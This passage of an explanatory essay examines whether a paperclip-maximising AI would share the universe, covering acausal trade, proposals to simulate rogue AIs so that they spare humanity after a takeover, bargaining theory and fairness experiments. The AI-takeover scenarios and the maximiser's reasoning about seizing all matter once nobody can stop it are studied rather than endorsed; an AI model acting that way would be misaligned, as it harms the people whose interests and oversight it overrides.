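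The winner also has no clear reason to share. Once the paperclip agent controls the universe, it knows that it won and that the staple agent will never be able to do anything in return. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, devised a puzzle with this structure that he called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor hands over a much larger sum, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. A person who has just seen tails can only lose by paying, though before the toss the same person would want to be someone who pays.

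Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it follows the plan that looked best before it learned how things turned out. If a pledge looked worthwhile in advance but breaking it would now yield more paperclips, an updateless maximiser keeps it and an ordinary one breaks it. Both maximise expected paperclips, but the updateless one calculates the expectation from its earlier beliefs and the ordinary one from its current beliefs. The definition of a maximiser doesn't specify which beliefs to use.

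### Paying an AI from the worlds where it lost

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that humans could use a similar idea to protect themselves. His example is a rogue AI in 2040 that is about to turn the Earth into computers so that it can calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. Long before then, someone publicly promises that if humanity builds a friendly AI instead, they will have it create a copy of the rogue, with the same memories and observations, so that the copy believes it is about to take over. They will let the copy finish its calculation if it spares humanity, and switch it off before it finishes if it doesn't. The real rogue has read about the promise and can't tell whether it is the copy.

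In Nelson's stronger version, the humans who succeed ask their friendly AI which promise would have worked best on the rogue, then act as if they had made it, so no one has to think of the right promise beforehand. A rogue that can work out the answer has the same reason to behave well as if it had read the promise.

An AI might still take the risk. If seizing the Earth gives it a 99% chance of finishing its sum and sparing the Earth gives it a 90% chance, it should seize the Earth when it is more than about 91% sure that it isn't the copy. Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, listed other ways for the plan to fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to assume that it wasn't in one. Its goal might also refer only to things outside any simulation. He thought the plan had a small but not negligible chance of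 success and, with so much at stake, might be worth trying.

A paperclip maximiser would probably have the kind of goal that Nelson worried about. Unlike a digit calculated inside a simulation, a simulated paperclip wouldn't count towards the AI's goal, so the humans would have to offer real ones. Switching off the copy is also a threat, because the humans would be using their resources to make things worse for the AI in order to influence it. Soares argues that an agent following logical decision theory ignores threats, because giving in would invite more.

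Nesov recast the threat as a trade. In his version, a paperclip maximiser has wiped out humanity and later notices that humans might have built a friendly AI instead. That friendly AI would have given part of its universe to paperclips if it expected the same in return. So the maximiser gives part of its own universe to human values, perhaps by recreating humanity from surviving records. How much it gives depends on how likely the friendly AI was. Nesov later said he had become significantly less certain of the argument.

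*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal. If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, humanity uses a small part of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the humans outside watch what it does. It passes if it leaves people free to live on the simulated Earth for at least a billion years and modifies itself so that it will never harm them. It must make this modification before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, while one that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

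A paperclip maximiser that spares the Earth gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. It should spare the Earth if it thinks the chance that it's in a simulation is more than 1 in 11. An AI that becomes convinced that its world is real can still turn everything else into paperclips, but by then it can no longer choose to harm the people on Earth.

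Matolcsi designed the proposal to avoid several of Soares's objections. Soares had considered a plan in which humans get half the universe from the AI and use part of it to reward simulated copies of the AI for their generosity. He pointed out that an AI that gave up half and got back 1% would end up with 51%, when it could have kept 100%. In Matolcsi's proposal, humans reward the AI from worlds they won without its help, and they offer ten planets in return for one. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that has just become able to take over, not an all-knowing mind, and the humans who build them will have a superintelligence of their own. Matolcsi also rejects using torture as a threat.

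This can't produce an even split, because of how much humans would have to give in return. Suppose humans have a 1% chance of ending up in control, and an updateless paperclip maximiser is deciding whether to be the kind of AI that spares the Earth. It loses one planet in 99% of cases and gains whatever humans give it in the other 1%, so it comes out ahead if they give more than 99 planets. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily do that. But to get half of the universe in the worlds where they lose, humans would have to give more than 49 universes in the worlds where they win. Even with a one-in-three chance of winning, they would have to hand over everything. They can swap half for half only if the odds are even, and then the maximiser gains nothing.

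By sparing humanity, the AI may also lose more than a planet, because avoiding harm to people could slow its expansion, and every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Competition with expanding aliens could raise the loss to one part in a hundred million. He thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families to give up one part in ten million. He accepts that people who value the universe linearly shouldn't want the trade, because it gives up several planets for one.

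A deal with an AI that had a capped goal could get humans much more. If the AI wanted only to survive or to finish some large but limited task, Matolcsi would guarantee that outcome to any simulated AI that handed over its world to a successor serving human values. A simulated AI that only spared the Earth would have a 50% chance of getting what it wanted, and one that refused to cooperate would have at most a 25% chance. A real AI with such a goal might then hand over almost the whole universe to improve its odds. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't, because it could turn every galaxy into more paperclips.

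Soares had already objected, in response to a similar proposal, that humans might never have had much chance of success. If success was as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, then trading away all the matter in the worlds where they succeeded would hardly get them one star in the others. Matolcsi doubts the chance is anywhere near that low. He also thinks the relevant question is how often civilisations broadly like ours succeed, perhaps starting from 200 years ago, rather than how likely we are to succeed now.

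Soares and Matolcsi also disagree about whether humans would simulate the right AIs. A surviving civilisation doesn't know which AI would have killed it. Soares thinks there are so many possibilities that any particular AI should be overwhelmingly confident that nobody has simulated it. Matolcsi replies that the AI is just as ignorant. Suppose half of civilisations survive, and each survivor runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that can't tell which details of its world are typical of real worlds should therefore think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. Soares answers that an AI that finds itself in an orderly universe should favour the simplest explanation, which is that the universe is real. But he admits that nobody has a full theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should weigh such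 hypotheses, so neither argument is decisive.

### Distant agents that reason alike

Some of the worlds in these bargains never came to exist. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld developed a version that assumes only a very large universe, with many civilisations too far apart to affect one another. Some of these civilisations probably contain agents that think much as we do but want different things.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are two AIs with identical code in separate rooms. If one cooperates, it can be almost certain that the other does too, although neither can influence the other. Under evidential decision theory, an agent prefers the action that would be the best news, so the theory favours cooperation here. Logical decision theory does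 too. Oesterheld suggests that we are in a similar position with distant agents that reason as we do, so giving some weight to their goals is evidence that they are giving some weight to ours.

It could also change how people promote their own values. Someone who campaigns to spread their values gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are campaigning for different ones, and these efforts may cancel out.

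Treutlein (2023) turned the idea into a bargaining problem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Agents come in types, each with its own goal, circumstances and beliefs about how common the other types are. When there are very many agents, what one agent does in its own region barely affects its total, even by its own standards. That total depends almost entirely on what all the agents do together. Cooperation is good for paperclip agents if they expect to gain more from the other types' cooperation than to lose from their own type's cooperation.

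For example, suppose a paperclip agent thinks that 60% of the agents who reason like it want paperclips and 40% want staples. It then expects to gain from the bargain only if each staple agent adds more than 1.5 times as many paperclips as each paperclip agent gives up. If staple agents also think that their own type makes up 60%, they need the same return. Two linear types in identical regions can't both get that return, because each tonne one type gives up yields only a tonne for the other. They could if each type's region were sufficiently better suited to making the other's product, which is more plausible for regions far apart than for two rivals on the same planet.

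Treutlein also considers two types whose resources bring diminishing returns. The table applies this to square-root and logarithmic returns when both types have equal resources and the same belief about how common the other type is. Each type gives the other's goal the share of its resources that is best for both.

| Share of agents thought to be the other type | Given to the other goal, square-root returns | Gain over not cooperating, square-root returns | Given to the other goal, logarithmic returns |
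|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% | 10% |

The first row repeats the pledge between square-root agents, but with a population of distant agents instead of a coin toss. As the other type becomes rarer, there are fewer agents to trade with and each gives less, so with square-root returns the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the share that an agent believes are of the other type. Treutlein finds that the gain shrinks more slowly with logarithmic returns. The split is even only if each agent thinks the two types are equally common.

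Dividing the gains is harder when the agents can't communicate. Oesterheld suggested that everyone maximise the sum of all the goals after putting them on a common scale. Treutlein proves that a Pareto-optimal result requires everyone to maximise the same weighted sum, as Harsanyi's theorem suggests. But he objects to getting the weights from a rule for rescaling utilities, since this could leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He proposes the Nash bargaining solution instead. It could serve as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too, and agents that reason alike might all arrive at it on their own.

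The disagreement point, meaning the outcome without a deal, still has to be chosen, because the agents hold no talks that could break down. Treutlein considers using the outcome where each agent pursues its own goal, which seems the natural choice. Another possibility is the outcome where each agent chooses the threat that most improves its bargaining position, though it's odd to give weight to threats that nobody can make. He also finds that groups may want to leave the deal. Two types that cooperate can make a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In some cases, if the disagreement point is everyone pursuing their own goal, every compromise that makes all the types better off than that gives some group a reason to break away.

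### How similar, and to whom?

These bargains depend on a connection between the agents' choices, which is easy to establish for identical programs but hard for other agents. A human who decides to cooperate gets some evidence about other humans who have read the same arguments, but perhaps very little about a distant superintelligence. Treutlein's model can include this doubt by counting agents that don't reason similarly enough as agents that never cooperate, which reduces the gains. The model doesn't define how similar their reasoning must be. Treutlein also proves that whenever some arrangement is better for every type than each pursuing its own goal, there are beliefs about how the agents' choices are related that would make it rational for all of them to follow it. An even split could be one such arrangement, but so could many others, and the proof doesn't establish which beliefs the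 agents should have.

Powerful agents might do better by examining each other's reasoning directly. This is closer to what people usually mean by acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't interact but can reason about each other's choices. If A simulates B while B simulates A, the simulations could go on forever. *Acausal normalcy* suggests that the two could instead write proofs or arguments about each other, which can be self-supporting and so avoid the regress. This would let a maximiser cooperate only with agents that would do the same, but it requires an insight into the other agent's reasoning that the humans outside the paperclipper's box didn't have.

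Other agents may want the same resources. Soares asks why anyone who could influence a paperclip maximiser from afar would offer it something in return for sparing humans, rather than for building giant gold obelisks. A benefactor who only wanted more flourishing civilisations would need fewer resources to create them in a universe that already had a friendly AI. In a comment on *Things that could go wrong*, Michael Vassar pointed out that an AI might think some other kind of simulation more likely than one that rewards kindness to humans. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible but thinks the descendants of a civilisation like ours would have an unusually good reason to simulate its most dangerous moment. Bostrom explores this kind of trade in a draft paper, which FHI's *value porosity* describes as possible material for a "Hail Mary" approach to AI safety, for use if nobody is confident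 of controlling an AI when the time comes.

It's also hard to say which possible agents have a claim. In *Counterfactual trade*, owencb (2015) considers bargains with someone who would have had more power if the two positions had been reversed. One reader replied with the case of a white slaveowner in the United States in the early nineteenth century. It's hard to find a possible world where he and his slave have swapped places but everything else is the same, because the institutions that gave him his power would have to be different too. Nesov answered a similar worry by weighting each goal by the chance that an AI with that goal could have come to power, and counting only the AIs that would have returned the favour.

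That rule splits the universe evenly between paperclips and staples only if they were the only two contenders and had equal chances of winning. If a thousand goals had been equally likely to win, square-root agents that pledged equal shares would each get 0.1% of the universe. Each would prefer this deal to taking its chances, because it values a certain thousandth of the universe about 32 times as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance of all of it. A linear paperclip maximiser would value the two equally.

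## Why an equal share looks fair, and whether that moves a maximiser

In the bargains so far, two linear agents usually split evenly only when their power, patience or chances matched. People often choose half without checking whether these match. Two strangers who find $20 on the pavement will probably take $10 each without asking who would win a fight for it. If agents lean towards half for reasons other than their bargaining positions, a maximiser may have to take that into account even though it doesn't care about fairness.

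### A number both sides can guess

Suppose A and B each write down the share they want without talking to each other. If their demands add up to 100% or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. If A expects B to ask for 30%, A should ask for 70%, and if B expects A to ask for 70%, B should ask for 30%. The same is true of any two demands that add up to 100%, so rationality alone doesn't determine which pair the agents should choose.

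The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by looking for an answer that stands out, called a focal point or Schelling point. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had no way to arrange a place, and the most popular answer was Grand Central Station. An equal split stands out in a similar way, because the two sides don't have to decide who gets the larger share, as they would with a 60–40 split.

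A paperclip maximiser can use a focal point without seeing anything good in it. If it expects B to ask for half, it gets the most paperclips by asking for half too. But it would ask for 70% if it expected B to ask for 30%. The focal point also depends on the situation. If the agents were dividing two galaxies, they might settle on one each, even if one galaxy was twice the size of the other.

*Focal points and bargaining* (1993) reports an experiment on how such conventions form, using a simple bargaining game of Nash's. The experimenters trained different groups to use four different bargaining solutions, then had them keep playing. In the long run, the median player behaved as if maximising their own winnings, often to within a fraction of a penny. This gives little support to the idea that people follow a norm and ignore strategy.

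### Half as an assumption

The Nash bargaining solution gives equal shares to agents in equal positions, but Nash didn't prove that they should get them. He proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The agents don't pass up a deal that would be better for both.
- Changing the zero or the unit of either agent's utility doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the agents wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal.
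- If the agents' positions are indistinguishable, they get equal utility.

The last condition is the symmetry axiom. Suppose two linear agents are dividing uniform matter and get nothing if talks fail. The first condition makes them use all the matter and the symmetry axiom makes their shares equal, so each gets half. Without the symmetry axiom, the other three conditions would allow us to weight the two gains unequally, as in the 60–40 bargain between moral views, and could give A 80%.

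The best defence of the axiom is that an arbitrator who saw no difference between two parties would have no reason to favour either. The axiom is less convincing as a prediction, because agents with identical preferences can still differ in other ways. In Rubinstein's model, for example, one of two such agents gets more than half only because it makes the first offer.

### Three people and a pie

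In *The Bedrock of Fairness*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, who come across a pie in a forest. Yancy wants to give everyone a third. Zaire is hungry and demands half. Xannon agrees with Yancy about the pie but wants to settle the disagreement fairly too, by averaging everyone's proposals. Zaire would then get 39% and the others about 31% each. Yancy objects that this rewards Zaire for being selfish. Under the same rule, Zaire would have got 56% by demanding the whole pie. One reader pointed out that Xannon and Yancy could respond by each demanding half too, which would bring everyone back to a third.

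Xannon faces a regress, because people can also disagree about how to settle disagreements about fairness, and then about how to settle those disagreements. Yancy avoids this by holding that an equal division is fair whether or not anyone agrees. Yancy argues that a society that treated women as property would be unfair even if nobody in it had ever thought of objecting. Zaire replies that "fair" is only a word the others use to get more pie, and none of the three wins the argument.

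Yancy has in effect turned the symmetry axiom into a claim about what is right. Readers of the dialogue raised cases that this claim doesn't settle. One asked why Zaire doesn't divide himself in two, collect a quarter of the pie for each half and then merge again. People can't do this, but a paperclip agent that runs as software might be able to copy itself. If every agent got an equal share, a paperclip agent facing a single staple agent could make 98 copies, and together they would get 99% of the universe, whereas the copies would gain it nothing if the shares were equal for each goal. Another reader supposed that all three people had been poisoned and that the only antidote was a whole pie, in which case giving everyone a third would save nobody.

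Yudkowsky later wrote that equal shares had some charm as a human solution, because people arguing over a more complicated division tend to overestimate what they deserve. But he said he would laugh at the idea that AIs capable of examining their own reasoning perfectly would have to do the same.

### Rules that give different shares

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another way to divide the gains from a deal. Their rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other gained nothing. Like Nash's rule, it doesn't need a common unit of utility, because changing an agent's unit scales its gain and its maximum equally. Agents can reach this result through one round of simultaneous bids followed by a series of decisions to accept or reject, according to *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018).

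The two rules can disagree when one agent has less to gain. Suppose A can use all 100 units of matter and B can use only 60. Each values every unit it can use equally, and both get nothing without a deal. Nash's rule still gives each of them 50, because B's limit only rules out divisions that give B more than 60, and the even split is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 62.5 and B 37.5, so that each gets 62.5% of the most it could use.

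Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a rule that uses only how each agent ranks the possible outcomes. An agent's score for a division is the fraction of all possible divisions that it likes no better than that one. If A gets 70% of the matter, A's score is 0.7, because 70% of the possible divisions give it that much or less, and B's score is 0.3. The rule chooses the division that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible, which is an even split. The result is the same for linear, concave and convex agents, because they all rank divisions by how much matter they get.

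The table shows what happens when A's utility is linear in its share, B's utility is the square root of its share, and both get nothing if talks fail.

| Rule | What the rule does | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of the gains | 67% | 33% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gives both the same fraction of their maximum gain | 62% | 38% |
| Echenique and Núñez | Makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible | 50% | 50% |

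Echenique and Núñez also designed a procedure, the multimatum, that leads two self-interested agents, A and B, to this compromise. A offers a set of divisions. B can pick one of them or reply with a set at least as large, from which A has to pick. If A offers only the divisions that give it 70% or more, its set contains 30% of the possibilities. B can then reply with every division that gives A 30% or less, so A gets at most 30%. If A instead offers every division that gives it 40% or more, B picks the one that gives A exactly 40%. A does best by offering every division that gives it at least half, which results in an even split.

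The multimatum needs an outsider who can make both agents follow the rules, though the outsider doesn't need to know what they want. The procedure also doesn't let either agent opt out. An agent that expected to get 54% by fighting would have no reason to take part, and Echenique and Núñez leave procedures with such an outside option for future research.

Their rule also depends on how someone measures the set of possible divisions. When two agents want opposite things, the compromise is the division with half of the possibilities on each side. Measuring by tonnes of matter puts this point at 50–50, but staples would get only 20% if the divisions giving them less than that counted as half of the possibilities. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can justify any Pareto-optimal outcome in which neither agent gets its favourite result. They call their method simple and pragmatic,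 and say they have not solved the ethical problem of comparing two people's utilities.

According to Quanta Magazine (2016), two people can always divide a cake in a way that is efficient, leaves both equally satisfied and leaves neither preferring the other's piece. In the earlier example, giving A the planets and B the stars meets all three standards. But letting one person cut and the other choose may not produce such a division. If Alice cuts a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla, she has to put some of each flavour in both pieces or risk losing all the chocolate to Bob. With three or more people, sometimes no division meets all three standards, so they first have to decide which kind of fairness they want.

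### What people make equal

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, tested Nash's conditions on thirty pairs of people under three sets of rules. The agreements fitted the symmetry axiom and the condition about removing options nobody would have chosen, but they constantly violated the condition that changing an agent's unit of utility should make no difference. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare their gains with each other's whenever they can.

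For example, suppose two people with linear utility are dividing 60 chips, each worth two cents to the first person and one cent to the second. Nash's rule gives each of them 30 chips, because it treats the difference in value as only a difference in units. The first person then earns 60 cents and the second earns 30. People who want equal earnings would give the first person 20 chips and the second 40, so that both earn 40 cents.

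Two people can compare their expected winnings only if each knows what the other's prize is worth. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Shared information in bargaining*, review an experiment they ran in 1979 in which players divided lottery tickets instead of money. A player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize, and the prizes could differ. If the prizes are $1 and $3, a 50–50 split of the tickets gives the players equal chances, but the player with the smaller prize needs 75% of the tickets for their expected winnings to be equal. When players knew only their own prize, they tended to divide the tickets about equally. When they knew both prizes, their agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. Nash's rule would have given each player half the tickets in both cases.

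People therefore equalise different things depending on what they can see, which gives bargainers a reason to control what the other side sees. A player with a $3 prize would want to hide it, while one with a $1 prize would want both prizes to be known. A paperclip agent and a staple agent could have a similar dispute about metal. If a staple takes a third as much metal as a paperclip, making equal numbers of each would put 75% of the metal into paperclips. The paperclip agent would therefore prefer equal numbers, and the staple agent would prefer an equal split of the metal.

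In later experiments with free-form bargaining, a significant fraction of agreements divided the money equally even though one person would have earned more with no deal. People who accept such deals may care about fairness for its own sake, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't.

A common model of this concern, from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, subtracts something from a person's utility for getting less than the other side, which they call envy, and something for getting more, which they call guilt. Echenique and Núñez cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi with average values of 0.533 for envy and 0.326 for guilt:

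U = own share − 0.533 × shortfall − 0.326 × excess

In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder with these average values would refuse anything below about 26%, because a smaller share would be worth less to them than nothing. A paperclip maximiser that knew this would offer 26% and keep 74%. More envy would raise the minimum, but in this model no amount of envy raises it to half.

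In a dictator game, one person divides the money and the other has to accept. In this model, a person with average guilt keeps everything. Keeping another 1% of the money widens the gap between the two shares by 2%, but the added guilt offsets only 0.65% of the money, so the person still gains by keeping it. Only someone with a guilt value above 0.5 would give away half. In experiments, many people give an amount between nothing and half, which this simple model can't explain, but people usually keep more than half even though they care about fairness.

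Guilt can also be a disadvantage. Echenique and Núñez find that their compromise rule gives the smaller share to the person who feels more guilt if both people's guilt values are below 0.5. An agent with almost no guilt would therefore get more than half when dealing with an average person.

### Refusing just often enough

Someone who wanted half from a maximiser could refuse every smaller offer, but if the two sides sincerely disagreed about what was fair, they could end up with nothing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looks for a less wasteful policy. He imagines two agents that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If they always cooperate, each gets 12 points, and if they always defect, each gets 8. One agent will accept only a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9. The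 second agent would get one point more by agreeing than if both always defected, but then anyone who could read its code would offer it only deals like that.

Now suppose the first agent sincerely believes that the fair result is 13 for itself and 11 for the other. Yudkowsky suggests that the second agent accept a deal that is worse for both of them than 12 each, such as 11 for the first agent and 10 for itself. Both still get more than 8. The first agent gets a point less than it would with 12 each, so it has no reason to exaggerate what it thinks is fair. Yudkowsky concedes that he has assumed a definition of a fair result, since there is no standard way to split utilities evenly. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea by giving each agent a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

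In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves, which here means 12 for the first agent and 11 for the second. This is better for both than 11 and 10. But an agent's payoff would no longer depend on how much it leaves for the other, so an agent that took even slight pleasure in harming others could do so without reducing its own payoff.

Yudkowsky later used probability to solve the problem. Suppose the paperclip agent proposes a division, the staple agent thinks half is fair, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. If the paperclip agent demands a share x, the staple agent accepts with a probability slightly below

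0.5/x

If the demand is for 60%, this limit is about 83%, so the staple agent might accept 82% of the time. The paperclip agent then expects 0.82 × 60% = 49.2%, slightly less than it would get by offering half. The staple agent expects 0.82 × 40% = 32.8%, whereas always refusing would leave it with nothing.

| Share demanded | Chance that the staple agent accepts | Paperclip agent expects | Staple agent expects |
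|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 82% | 49.2% | 32.8% |
| 75% | 65% | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| 90% | 54% | 48.6% | 5.4% |

A linear maximiser facing this policy offers half because that maximises the number of paperclips it expects to get. If it has a different idea of fairness, the two can still usually reach a deal. For example, if it sincerely insisted on equal numbers of paperclips and staples, which would give it 75% of the metal, the staple agent would agree almost two thirds of the time.

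The right probability of accepting an unfair demand depends on what the proposer wants. If the value of matter to the proposer rises with the square of its share, the staple agent has to accept a 60% demand less than 69% of the time to make that demand unprofitable. A responder that knows nothing about the proposer's preferences can't work out a safe probability, so it should refuse. A responder also has to consider the proposer's other opportunities. In Yudkowsky's example, selling someone half as many paperclips at a worse price does nothing to discourage unfair demands if the buyer can get the rest next door on the same terms.

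The staple agent must also be able to stick to its policy. Once it has an offer of 40%, accepting for certain is better than accepting with 82% probability. An agent that considered only what its choice would cause would take any offer above zero, and a paperclip agent that could predict this would demand nearly everything. The policy therefore works best for agents that follow logical decision theory or can bind themselves in advance. People who expect to bargain again may also have reason to follow it, because a reputation for accepting bad offers would attract more bad offers.

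### When refusing stops working

If a refusal leads to war, the paperclip agent still expects to get something. Call this amount d. For the demand x to be worse than an offer of half, the chance of acceptance has to be below

(50 − d)/(x − d)

where all the amounts are units out of 100. Suppose war destroys 10 units and the odds are even, so that fighting is worth 45 to each side. The staple agent can discourage a demand for 54 by accepting it less than 56% of the time. If the paperclip agent has a 54% chance of winning, fighting is worth 48.6 to it, and the limit falls to 26%. Above about 56%, as in the earlier example, it expects more than half from fighting, so no pattern of refusals can make it settle for half.

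A shared norm of fairness might change those odds. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Xannon imagines coming across a murderer and a victim in an alley, and says that the victim's plea, unlike the murderer's wishes, can win over a bystander. Suppose the paperclip agent has a 60% chance of beating the staple agent, but a third agent will side with the staple agent if the paperclip agent demands more than half. If that cuts the paperclip agent's chance of winning to 45%, the expected value of fighting falls from 54 units to 40.5, and taking half becomes the better choice. The paperclip agent still cares only about paperclips, but it takes half because the third agent cares about fairness.

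One reader expected Zaire to take half the pie while Xannon and Yancy were still arguing about fairness. If nobody can stop him, he doesn't need to make an offer that the others could refuse. A commenter on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* considers a similar case, in which Alice makes all the decisions and Bob can't punish her. The commenter feels that fairness should still matter to Alice, and suggests that it may then belong in her utility function instead of her strategy, though this might commit people to helping random aliens in their daily lives. A paperclip maximiser's utility function has no term for fairness. Other agents who care about fairness can get staples a share while they are able to refuse a deal or join a fight. Once they can't, the maximiser turns the remaining matter into paperclips.

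## Whether reason requires a compromise between goals

So far, the maximiser has had reason to give up matter only when other agents could fight it, trade with it or refuse to deal with it. It might still be making a mistake when it takes everything, even if nobody can stop it. Someone who thinks so could argue in three steps:

- The universe doesn't favour any goal over any other.
- So every goal has equal standing.
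- So every goal should get an equal share.

If this argument works, it applies to any agent that can reason, however powerful. It appeals to people partly because pursuing only your own goal looks arbitrary. The paperclip agent wants paperclips only because of how it came about, and with a slightly different history it might have wanted staples. *In search of benevolence* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a similar pull to set aside the values he happened to start with and help everyone get what they want. In a later essay, Carlsmith says that enacting a "universal compromise will" can seem to restore the objectivity that ethics loses if there are no objective values, though he rejects the idea in its pure form.

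### If nothing is privileged, nothing may be owed

Philosophers have long argued that because people's values vary, none is objectively better than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people disagree about what is good and bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Modern versions of this argument target moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch (2008) thinks that some of these versions clearly fail, and that others raise a challenge realists may well be able to meet. So if one agent wants paperclips and another wants staples, that doesn't show that neither product is better.

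Suppose, though, that neither making paperclips nor making staples is objectively worth pursuing. The two goals are then equal only in that there is no objective reason to pursue either, which gives no agent a reason to devote half the matter to each. Dividing the matter equally between all goals is itself a goal that an agent might or might not have, and if no goal is objectively worth pursuing, there is no objective reason to pursue this one.

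*The error in the error theory* (2008) accepts that nothing has absolute authority but denies that moral claims presuppose such authority. On this view, people could truthfully call it wrong to take everything even though no absolute standard condemns it. But that verdict would come from the moral concepts people use, not from the lack of any privileged goal.

### From equal standing to equal shares

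If the two goals have equal standing, an agent could respect that in several ways. It could toss a fair coin for the whole stock of matter, or give the goals equal weights and maximise the sum. But if the matter is uniform, equal weights make every division equally good, so the second rule would allow the agent to make only paperclips.

Even if two goals have equal standing, we need a further assumption to conclude that each should get half the universe. For example, each goal's claim might weaken as it gets more matter, or leaving one goal with nothing might be a wrong that no gain to the other could make up for. Many people believe something like this about human needs. Someone who believes it about staples has to explain why staples are like human needs in this respect.

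The argument also doesn't establish how many goals to count. If pencils count alongside paperclips and staples, each goal gets a third. If large and small paperclips count as separate goals, paperclips get two thirds and staples get one third. An agent could have endlessly many goals, so each goal's equal share shrinks towards nothing as the list grows. The list would also include having as few paperclips as possible, the opposite of the maximiser's goal. Carlsmith wonders whether every ranking of outcomes has a reversed counterpart, in which case adding them all up might give no guidance at all.

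If the universe favours no goal, it doesn't favour the goals that agents actually have, so its neutrality doesn't justify the obvious repair, which is to count only those goals. A better reply is that agents, unlike goals, have standing. This is more plausible, since it's easier to see how someone could wrong an agent that wants staples than how they could wrong staples. But it replaces the original argument with a different one, which needs a theory of which agents count and how to weigh what they want.

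### Nothing to disagree about

Meeting halfway often makes sense when people disagree about a fact. If two equally reliable surveyors measure the same field as 60 and 70 metres long, 65 metres is a sensible estimate. A compromise between goals might seem sensible for the same reason.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser don't disagree about anything. Two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and could be wrong about it. The paperclip agent works out which action leads to the most paperclips, and the pencil agent works out which leads to the most pencils. Each can accept both answers. Neither is estimating how many paperclips there *ought* to be, so a compromise would not reduce any error.

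Yudkowsky thought human disagreements are usually different. In his example, Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally thinks it isn't. Yudkowsky compared a person's morality to a computation whose full results the person hasn't seen, so Bob can be wrong about what his own values imply. He might be mistaken about what a fetus can perceive, or his religious upbringing might affect his judgement in a way he would reject if he noticed it. Bob and Sally can therefore correct each other. Yudkowsky warned against concluding too quickly that other people are just "different optimization processes". He thought even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him.

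The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this account can't explain moral disagreement. If Bob's claim is true whenever Bob's own norms prohibit abortion, then Sally, who has different norms, can't contradict him. Yudkowsky replied that Bob and Sally have enough in common to be discussing the same thing. Chappell's objection would matter more for the maximisers if everyone who asks what ought to be done were asking the same question, whatever their values. A paperclip agent that asked it could then get the answer wrong, though it might never ask.

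### Would a cleverer agent find the right goal?

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a very intelligent agent would probably ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, and would act on the answer. The essay borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. His preferences are consistent, but they seem irrational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. A fully rational person would notice this and start caring about pain on Tuesdays too. In the same way, the essay argues, a superintelligence would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goal.

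The essay adds that an agent capable of taking over the world would need to know a lot of mathematics, and that if it can discover mathematical facts, which aren't about the physical world, it should be able to discover moral facts too. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it strange that an AI would master human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never use it to question its own directive. He accepts that this is possible but doesn't think it's obvious.

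The opposing view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. *General purpose intelligence* notes exceptions. For example, an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. The paper therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal that isn't too complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

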